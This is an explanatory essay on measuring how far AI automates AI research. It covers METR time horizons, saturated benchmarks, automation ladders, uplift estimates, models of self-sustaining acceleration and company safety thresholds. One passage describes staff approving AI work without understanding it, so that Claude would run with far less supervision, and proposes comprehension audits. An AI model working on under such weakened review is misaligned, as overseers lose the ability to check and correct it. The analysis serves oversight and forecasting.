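METR's best-known measure expresses AI ability in hours of human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

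1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. There are more than a hundred tasks, some of them from RE-Bench, and most involve software, machine learning or computer security.
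3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

In its simplest form the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2. If β is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h, because 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. A model with a four-hour horizon at 50% would then have a one-hour horizon at 80%, so a criterion has to name the success rate as well as the hours.

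The horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work alone, as is often assumed. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The human times come from contractors who had never seen the code, and a colleague who knew the project would need less time. An agent's chance of success on a particular task at its 50% horizon can be far from even. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

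Equal proportional increases in an AI system's time horizon do not represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

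The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that if METR's timings were wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon would move up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every four months, the error would shift the date on which a model reached, say, 100 hours by about five months. That would matter a lot for a bet on a particular month, but hardly at all for a government deciding whether to prepare.

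### Why tests fill up before the milestone arrives

Once models get nearly full marks on a test, the test can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. Anthropic gives the examples of SWE-bench and CORE-Bench. Scores on SWE-bench, the set of real software problems, went from a few percent to nearly 100% in two years. CORE-Bench asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, and scores went from about 20% in 2024 to nearly full marks fifteen months later. Someone who had picked either test as the criterion for automated research would have had to declare research automated or change the criterion. The declaration might have been wrong, because a model that can rerun other people's experiments can't necessarily think of its own.

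Time horizons have no maximum in principle, because a task can always be longer, but METR's set of tasks limited the horizons it could measure. On 14 January 2026, when the leading model had a horizon of about five hours, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that within weeks METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR estimates the horizon from where a model starts to fail, and Opus 4.6 failed too few tasks to show where that was. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so nobody could have used those tasks to check Cotra's prediction, even though 24 hours was a clear number.

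Opus 4.6 also got the maximum score on tests that Anthropic had used to rule out certain abilities in earlier models, so the company had to rely on a survey of its own researchers, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

Tests run out of hard tasks partly because timing experts on long ones takes so much work. Timing three experts on each of 50 month-long tasks would take 150 months of skilled work, even if nobody gave up. A deeper reason is that a test needs tasks a computer can mark, and those are also the easiest tasks to train on. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful attempts, which works best when a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but is harder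 to apply to choosing a new research direction. Developers are therefore improving models at the same parts of research that the tests cover, without making progress on the rest of the milestone.

METR tried to deal with both problems in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that on the long tasks, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now do what takes a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

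Models did much worse on the tasks that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In TasteVal, however, a model chose experiments better than the best experts did. The model in TasteVal was given a goal and could find out from its experiments whether it was getting closer. A model designing a test has to work out what is worth measuring, and only a person can tell it whether it succeeded. "Research judgement" is evidently more than one skill, so anyone who uses the phrase in a criterion has to specify which skill they mean.

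Records of real work are a useful check on the tests. In November, OpenAI reported that its agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) breaks that average down by type of job. The agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of the complex coding jobs on inference, the software that runs a finished model. If success falls as tasks get longer, the 46% average suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours at OpenAI, far short of a working week.

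The gap is even larger at an 80% success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% horizons that benchmark scores imply with those that OpenAI and Google recorded in their own work. For the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the well-known charts badly mislead people about what AI can do.

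Naam's comparison may make the charts look less reliable than they are, because nobody could carry out some of the requests people really make. Suppose 15% of what staff ask for is impossible or hopelessly vague. An agent would then have to succeed at 94% of everything else to reach 80% overall, and its measured horizon could be minutes long even if it was very capable. The comparison is still a good reason to distrust any criterion that treats a week-long horizon on a test as a week of real research, and a criterion such as "AI can do week-long tasks" should specify whose tasks it means.

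### Ladders of automation

Several people have published series of milestones, so that a dispute need not depend on a single test. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, names its milestones after the job that AI could take over. Its forecasts, published with the scenario in 2025, begin with a superhuman coder. A system qualifies if a company could use 5% of its computing to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does the same for the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including deciding what to try. A higher milestone is the top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Quickly, There’s No Time* "could automate all white-collar work".

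The numerical thresholds make the coder and researcher milestones unusually definite, but they also mean the milestones would be reached late. A system that did the best researcher's job at three times the speed would transform a company and still be far from qualifying as a SAR. The milestones also depend on what a system is able to do, so a company could reach one without replacing anybody.

Cotra's ladder asks what would happen if the people disappeared. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she notes that removing all the people from farming would cut output by 100%, however many tractors were left. Her three milestones for AI research are:

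- Adequacy: the loss from removing all the people is less than 100% for the first time, because AI can make at least some progress alone.
- Parity: removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people would.
- Supremacy: removing the people would speed progress up.

She also defines full automation, a milestone between parity and supremacy. AI reaches it when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, a threshold she calls "pretty arbitrary". The invented figures below show how the milestones differ, with the company's normal progress set at 100.

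| Stage | Progress with AI alone | Progress with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 40 |
| Adequacy | 3 | 30 |
| Parity | 25 | 20 |
| Full automation | 76 | 10 |
| Supremacy | 104 | 5 |

The two columns don't add up to 100, because people and AI each make the other more productive. In the first row, AI more than doubles what the people achieve, but it would achieve nothing without them. Someone who looks only at how much AI helps would miss this dependence on people.

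Cotra thought AI was close to adequacy but had probably not reached it. If agents replaced all the researchers, she expected the agents to get "catastrophically stuck" within weeks. She admits that it will be hard to notice when AI reaches adequacy, because no company would hand over its research to a system that can barely do it. A company could run a smaller version of the test by locking its staff out of one project. The lockout would have to last well beyond a few weeks, because the agents could at first follow plans that people had already made.

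Epoch AI's automation scale classifies work that has already happened, so it needs no such experiment. Anthropic used it for the August 2026 figures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the company put 26% of the work at the level where Claude "leads" and more than 90% at "AI collaborates" or higher. Almost two-thirds of the work therefore falls between the two thresholds. The same data would meet a criterion of "AI does half the research" if all work at "AI collaborates" or higher counted, but not if only the work Claude "leads" did.

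At the "leads" level a person still approves the result, but Bodkin and colleagues object that people can approve work without understanding it. If staff gradually stopped reading what they approved, Claude would work with much less supervision, but the 26% might not change. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors question staff about their projects, with staff answering without AI help, and stop work on anything the staff can't explain.

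Their paper also mentions a ladder by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny put Anthropic on step 3, "pushing toward 4". At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, while people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny calls the loop "fully closed" at this step, but by the definitions of full RSI it would still be open because people are steering.

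### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

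The date was the best part of this criterion, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it. The rest was weaker, partly because the definition includes no success rate, so an agent that completed one multi-day task in ten could arguably count. OpenAI also chose the measurements, made them and announced the result, with nobody outside the company in a position to reject it.

This wording allows the November figures to support either side. A critic could ask how agents that fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks can be doing work that takes days. OpenAI could answer that the agents finish 46% of these tasks without help, and that an intern is allowed help.

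The second goal has the same weakness. OpenAI describes the automated researcher as a system that works under human supervision "to further progress on deep learning and alignment". A system that had produced one modest result would fit that description. Before March 2028, the company could still publish a list of projects and a required success rate, and name an outside judge.

### Why the share of code is a poor criterion

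The share of new code written by AI is a bad criterion for AI doing the research, though it is easy to collect and understand, and companies like to announce it. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all reported by 2026 that AI wrote at least 75% of their new code.

The main problem with measuring AI's share of the work is that AI also increases the total. If a team writes 100 lines a day by hand, and an AI agent adds 400 lines of tools and cleanup that nobody would have bothered with before, the AI's share is 80%, but the team's own work goes no faster. Some of this happens at Anthropic, where in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful and made one kind of error a thousand times rarer, but most of them would probably have waited without Claude.

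The figure also has little room to rise. As it goes from 80% to at most 100%, AI might go from typing what engineers ask for to running all of the company's research. Compilers, which turn human-readable code into instructions for a chip, have written almost all such instructions for decades without doing the research.

### Measures to use instead

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of automation and its effects, and warns that no single one is reliable. Several track how a company spends its money and its people's time, and these measures are harder to inflate than counts of lines of code. The table lists the measures most directly related to the share of work AI does, with a reason each could mislead.

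| Measure | What AI taking over would look like | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share of research spending | Computing takes more of the budget, and pay takes less | Larger training runs, or dearer chips |
| Distribution of computing | More of the company's chips run AI agents that do research | Agents that use a lot of computing to little effect |
| Number of researchers | Research output grows while staff numbers don't | More computing for each person |
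| Researchers' time | People stop coding and running experiments, and mostly set goals and check results | A reorganisation that moves coding to other teams |
| AI permission lists | Agents may start large runs or change shared code without asking | A company that has become careless |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | AI recommends which projects to fund, and people agree | People who ask for AI's advice and then ignore it |

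The capital share needs the most care, because it can rise even when AI has not taken over anyone's job. A company that spends $1 billion on research staff and $4 billion on computing has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its computing to train a bigger model, the share rises to 89%. A better figure would compare researchers' pay only with the cost of agents that do research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November post subtitled *The jagged frontier*, includes such a comparison, along with data on how researchers spend their time. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's heaviest users ran up as much as $23,000 a day in agent costs, which would come to more than $5 million over a working year. Even this measure can be misleading, because as agents get cheaper, a company could halve its spending on them while they did more of the work.

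Time use is probably the best of the six for a criterion. It comes closest to measuring what people still do, and it can keep changing long after the code figure has reached its limit. Chan and colleagues think companies would need somewhat more effort to collect it than headcount or spending. It also depends on honest records, and staff who know that a threshold is near may record coding time as "review".

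Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders could estimate headcount and computing from public sources, while companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence. They say these figures might be published only as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but would also hide a company far ahead of the others.

Bodkin and colleagues complain that such measures come without a threshold at which anyone has to act. People who disagree can set one themselves. For example, they could agree that AI does most of the research at a company once, for six months in a row, its researchers have spent less than a tenth of their time on anything except setting goals and checking results.

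### The milestones researchers named

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about how AI might automate their work. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and nine were academics. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so the sample probably leans towards those who take the idea seriously.

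Seventeen of them described a similar path, from AI that is good at coding to AI that does research. Field and colleagues divide it into three stages. AI first speeds up researchers, then handles parts of a project while people keep control of the overall direction, and finally runs complete cycles of research alone. One researcher expected a fivefold gain in coding speed from the first stage and a three- to fivefold gain from the second. Because these estimates overlap, the stages evidently can't be distinguished by speed, and a criterion would have to record who did which part of the project.

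Four of the researchers said to watch the length of tasks AI can do, as it moves from software tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more. AI reached about 40 hours on METR's tests a little over a year later. But the researchers meant research projects, and OpenAI's agents still failed at most real tasks of two to four hours when they worked alone.

The interviewees' agreement ended at the last stage. Researchers at frontier companies were more inclined to expect explosive growth once AI could run the whole cycle, while the academics were more sceptical. They also disagreed about when it would happen and whether governments should set red lines for it. One interviewee said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that people worry about. Much of the history of AI testing, from chess to CORE-Bench, supports this. But if a red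 line is vague, a company can always say that it hasn't crossed it.

Almost all of them favoured more transparency, perhaps because many expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected this and only a fifth expected a public release. The reasons given for internal use were that companies would want to keep their lead, and would get more value from scarce chips by using them for their own research. METR's November update tested public models. If the best research models stay inside the companies, AI could meet an ability criterion months before anyone outside had a model to test.

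## Criteria based on how fast AI progress goes

A criterion can be based on how fast the models get better rather than on who does the research. The imagined future of 2028, in which progress went three times as fast but staff still chose the experiments, would meet a speed criterion. This kind of criterion also requires less from the companies, because outsiders can test released models and plot the scores. But "three times as fast" doesn't specify the measure or the earlier period, so people can choose their own, and things other than AI can also speed up progress.

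### The acceleration factor

The acceleration factor is the present rate of progress divided by the baseline rate:

F = (gain per year now) / (gain per year in the baseline period).

Suppose a company's best scores on an index of AI ability, recorded each October from 2022 to 2026, are 100, 104, 110, 120 and 140. The company gained 20 points in the latest year and 10 in the year before, so F = 20/10 = 2. Other reasonable choices give different answers for the same company and year.

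| Choice | Gain in the latest year | Baseline gain per year | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline is the year before | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Baseline is the three years before | 20 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Another index, with fewer coding tests | 12 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Released models only | 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Best model from any company | 16 | 12 | 1.3 |

Progress had already been quickening, so the longer baseline takes in slower years and gives a larger factor. The score of 140 came from a model that the company had not released, and its best released model scored 134. In the last row, a rival had the best model in 2024 and 2025, with scores of 112 and 124, so part of the company's acceleration was catching up. (METR's estimate for Anthropic is just as sensitive. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 with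 other companies' models included.)

A criterion that uses the phrase "twice as fast" also has to specify the scale on which progress is measured. If a model's time horizon goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and then 8 in successive years, the yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4 hours, and progress seems to double in speed every year. Measured in doublings, the gain is one a year, and F stays at 1.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

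Single tests fill up too quickly to show a trend over several years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by putting scores from many tests on one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) spells out the arithmetic for a mathematics index on a matching scale. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and a model one unit better has a 73% chance. A computer looks for the abilities and difficulties that come closest to reproducing all the recorded results at once. Epoch can then compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they never took the same test, as long as models in between took both kinds.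 It stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

A point on the ECI has no meaning by itself, but it can be converted into effective compute, which combines the effects of larger training runs and better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points. A rise of 6 points a year then corresponds to multiplying effective compute by about 2.5. Doubling the pace to 12 points a year squares that factor, to about 6.3.

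To find out whether progress had accelerated, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to past results and checked how well each predicted the results of later models. A pair of straight lines did best on three of four measures, which were the ECI, METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale) and the mathematics index. One line was for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the other was for ordinary models. Reasoning models brought a single jump in scores, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies have not trained for such conditions. It also had only about a year of earlier data, so a change in the trend would have been hard to detect.

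With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI puts the slopes at 14 points a year for the best reasoning models and 6 for the best models before them, so F is about 2.3. Public models would therefore have met a criterion of "twice as fast as in 2023 and 2024", with an acceleration that began in September 2024, when Claude was still writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code. But Epoch's line for reasoning models is straight, so with 2025 as the baseline, F is about 1 for early 2026. Only the earlier baseline counts the invention of reasoning models as acceleration.

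A speed criterion also needs a rule for deciding what caused a jump in scores, since the cause may be a larger training run. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, considers this possibility and notes that later models might then return to a slower pace of improvement. It adds that a company's own tests may overstate its models' abilities if the company works harder at the tests it uses most.

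### Three speeds that people confuse

A company that says AI has made its research "four times faster" could mean any of three things. Uplift is how much faster a researcher works with AI than without it. The speed of algorithmic progress is how quickly better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result. The speed of overall progress is how quickly the models improve, including gains from larger training runs.

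Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares all three measures for a hypothetical company where everybody works four times as fast. Research also needs experiments, and the supply of chips for running them has not quadrupled, so algorithmic progress is only about 2.15 times as fast. If algorithms account for two thirds of overall progress and larger training runs for the rest, overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. The company could truthfully report any of these three figures as its speedup.

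"Uplift" is ambiguous. A fourfold uplift may mean that AI is as useful as having all staff think, type and hold meetings four times as fast, which Redwood calls serial labour acceleration. It may mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many staff, which would help much less, because people get in one another's way and some work cannot be divided. Or it may mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, even though staff would not have done some of it otherwise. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in spring 2026, Redwood's best guess for serial labour acceleration was about 1.55 times.

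### Cotra's calculation

In November 2026, Cotra (2026) asked in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much AI must be helping the researchers for the pace to have doubled, as METR had found. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic.

The first step goes from overall progress to algorithms. Say that algorithms used to supply a share s of progress and larger training runs supplied the rest. If training runs keep growing at the old rate while overall progress doubles, then algorithmic progress must go m times as fast, where

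s·m + (1 − s) = 2, so m = 1 + 1/s.

m is 2.5 if algorithms supplied two thirds of progress, and 3 if they supplied half. Cotra gives 2.5 to 3 as the likely range, but widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

Cotra next converts algorithmic progress into labour, using a Cobb-Douglas model and assuming that labour and computing for experiments matter about equally. Algorithmic progress is then proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental computing. If the computing stays the same, making progress m times as fast takes m² times the labour, so progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour.

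Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so a company that improves its algorithms faster also uses up the easy ideas faster. Hiring used to make up for this, but Anthropic's workforce still grows at roughly the old rate, so AI has to make up a difference that grows every month. Cotra concludes that after several months of doubled progress, the uplift may have to be about 10, as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passes outside the company. She calls the figure very uncertain.

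The first two steps fit into one formula. If overall progress goes F times as fast and labour has an exponent α (½ in Cotra's version), the labour needed is

L = ((F − 1 + s)/s)^(1/α).

With F = 2, s = 2/3 and α = ½, L is 6.25. The table changes one assumption at a time from there.

| Assumption | If it fails | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI has doubled overall progress | AI has made it only 1.4 times as fast | 2.6 times |
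| Algorithms supply two thirds of progress | They supply one third | 16 times |
| Labour and experiments matter equally | Labour matters more (α = 0.7) | 3.7 times |
| Labour and experiments matter equally | Labour matters less (α = 0.3) | 21 times |

Redwood considers both alternative exponents somewhat plausible. The square root could also fail more drastically if experiments are a hard bottleneck, so that extra ideas must wait for chips to test them. No amount of labour would then double progress, and the acceleration would need another cause.

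The last step depends heavily on how long the doubled pace has lasted. Suppose, using the values from Cunningham and colleagues, that the number of people and the amount of experimental computing each used to triple every year, and that this was just enough to keep algorithms improving threefold a year. To keep algorithms improving at 2.5 times that rate, total research effort also has to grow 2.5 times as fast. Labour must make up the whole difference, so the uplift has to start at 6.25 and grow 27-fold within a year, passing 10 after about two months and 30 after about six. If improvements did not get harder to find, the uplift would stay at 6.25.

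Others give different estimates of the uplift needed to double overall progress. Redwood's own constants give 5.3, and Redwood reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about 8. In April, Anthropic said the doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it then saw, which would be around 40 if the staff's estimate of 4 was meant literally. The right level for a criterion that uses uplift to show that progress has doubled could therefore be anything from 5 to 40.

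### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

Cotra notes that her figure of 10 agrees surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because people have been badly wrong about how much AI helps them.

METR tested whether AI speeds up experienced programmers in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. The programmers listed tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the programmers believed AI had made them faster.

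AI has improved a great deal since then, and METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that ten people from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. But the trial had begun to miss the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held some tasks back. One avoided any issue that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, in case it was randomly assigned to the no-AI group. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken.

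METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its figures show, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) now calls this kind of trial unreliable, so the 2025 trial is not evidence that AI slows people down in 2026. The trial still shows that sincere, experienced people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

Surveys of staff have further problems. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that it gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. An answer of "12 times" is also hard to use without knowing the question. Cotra's calculation requires serial labour acceleration, but someone asked casually about uplift probably thinks of how long yesterday's work would have taken without AI.

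Records of output can be collected without asking anyone, but interpreting them requires a theory. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that merging eight times as much code, as Anthropic's staff do, implies an uplift above 2 under standard economic assumptions. That is far below 8, and also below what the staff say. A trial with fixed tasks would be a better source for a criterion, because people couldn't hold back the tasks they dislike. METR is considering that design, along with shorter and better-paid experiments.

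### When an acceleration sustains itself

Suppose the code running a company's chips uses half of their capacity, and AI rewrites the code until it uses nearly all of that capacity. Progress speeds up during the rewriting, then slows again because code can't use more than 100% of a chip. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. An acceleration is self-sustaining only if better AI keeps speeding up progress while all outside inputs, such as the number of staff and the supply of chips, stay the same.

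Whether it does depends on a race between two effects. Let A be the efficiency of the company's algorithms and R its total research effort, from people, AI and experiments together. Suppose that improvements get harder in proportion to what the company has already achieved, so that the growth rate of A is

g = k·R/A,

where k is a constant. When A doubles, the next doubling is twice as hard. But better algorithms also make better AI, which adds to R. If R more than doubles each time A doubles, growth speeds up. If R less than doubles, growth slows down.

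The table gives one case on each side of the line. In both, the first doubling takes 12 months, and for simplicity the pace changes only when a doubling is complete.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months, if each doubling multiplies research effort by 1.5 | Months, if it multiplies research effort by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 16 | 9.6 |
| Third | 21 | 7.7 |
| Fourth | 28 | 6.1 |
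| Fifth | 38 | 4.9 |

In the middle column, AI helps with the research throughout, and progress still slows. In the right-hand column, each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, so any number of doublings would fit into 60 months. This is the explosion that Good expected. Real research would run short of chips, data or ideas before then, and the 2.5 would fall.

Cunningham and colleagues write the general condition as a product of three responses:

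(return to research) × (research effort gained from better AI) × (AI ability gained from better algorithms) > 1.

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. The last term is the 6.5 from the ECI. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model one ECI point better has to raise research effort by about 15%.

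To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave no clear uplift at the start of that period and used Anthropic's reported fourfold uplift for the end. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. The product of the three terms is about 0.56, close to the middle column of the table. The true figure may be lower still, because Anthropic's reported uplift is probably too high and labour is only one part of research effort.

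But the 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was growing. If the first 8 points each added 3% and the last 8 each added 15%, the total would still be about fourfold, and the newest models would already be at the line. The result also depends on how fast algorithms improve. The paper lists another estimate, from 2026, of tenfold a year for the whole training process. Using that instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the line to about 7% a point, which puts 9% above it. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

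### Burtsev's reproduction number

An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same idea to research and asks how much new improvement each improvement brings about:

R_AI = χ·a/σ.

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and training to reach the next model, and σ is how fast research gets harder. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if the value of the whole expression is above 1, and fades if it is below 1.

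In Burtsev's examples, χ starts at 0.5 and σ at 2. With a = 3, the number is 0.75, so a gain of 1 leads to further gains of 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and so on, which never add up to more than 3. With a = 6, the number is 1.5, and the further gains keep growing, from 1.5 to 2.25 to 3.4 and so on. People may do much of the work in either case. A company can have a high χ if its staff check AI's ideas quickly and well, while a fully automated laboratory has a low χ if most of its results are useless.

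Cunningham and colleagues' condition has the same form, though Burtsev adds the delay before an improvement leads to better research. He also lets σ rise as a line of research approaches its limits. A company can therefore cross the threshold, accelerate for a while and then drop back below it until somebody finds a new approach that makes gains easier for a time.

### What a factor of 2 can and cannot show

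The economic model implies that a company can double its pace of progress without reaching self-sustaining acceleration. If staff, chips and training runs keep growing at their old rates, and each gain produces a further gain half as large, then one unit of progress from outside this feedback loop leads to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 units in total. The company settles at twice its old pace. In general, the factor is 1/(1 − ℓ), where ℓ is the product of the three terms in Cunningham and colleagues' condition. Their estimate of ℓ, 0.56, would eventually give a factor of about 2.3, still without self-sustaining acceleration.

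So an F of 2, even if AI caused all of it, could come from a company whose F will stay at 2 or from one whose F will keep rising. Cotra raises the second possibility, writing that naive extrapolation of a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. If staff and chips keep growing as before, an F that goes on rising from one model to the next means the feedback is getting stronger or has crossed the threshold, while a level F means it has done neither.

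The opposite mistake is to wait for visible acceleration. Just above the line, gains grow so slowly that nobody could distinguish them from ordinary progress. Burtsev's formula shows how slowly. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and six months for an improvement to come back as better research, the lead from a small extra gain takes at least 1.9 years to double, however fast the research goes. At the much slower pace that Burtsev uses for his illustrations, it takes more than 40 years. In one of his scenarios the number rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before AI reaches human level, and AI still gets there 11 years sooner than it would without feedback. In another it never reaches 1, and AI still gets there almost three years sooner. (Burtsev offers these as examples of the mechanism and not as forecasts.)

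A criterion applied to one company can also miss the effect of its progress on other companies. Suppose two equally matched companies each make progress, and every unit of it leads to 0.7 units of further progress at the same company and 0.4 at the other, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. An auditor who examined each company separately would pass both, because 0.7 is below the threshold of 1, even though each unit leads to 1.1 units across the two companies combined.

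People who want to know whether acceleration is self-sustaining should therefore measure the feedback directly. A company could give its newest model to half of its research teams, chosen at random, and the previous model to the rest, then compare their results after three months. Dividing the difference in results by the gap between the models in ECI points gives a figure to compare with the 15%. Nobody would have to give up AI, so the company should lose fewer volunteers than METR did. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a result and whether the threshold is 15% or 7%. They would also need to repeat the comparison with each new model, because the effect is changing.

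## The thresholds AI companies and international statements have written

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy with a criterion for AI self-improvement and a list of what the company will do once its models meet it. These thresholds matter more than most criteria because the companies that wrote them hold the evidence, and because crossing one should have consequences for the company. But each company interprets its own threshold and can rewrite it, as Anthropic did three times between February and July 2026.

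### The current wording

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has the most detailed threshold of the three. Anthropic's models can cross it in either of two ways:

1. Substitution: the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
2. Acceleration: Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities to improve at double the baseline rate, and it is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause.

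The second requires progress to be twice the rate Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations without such help.

A footnote explains what "double" means. If training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient. That is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one year, which is also what Cotra's formula gives when algorithms supply half of all progress.

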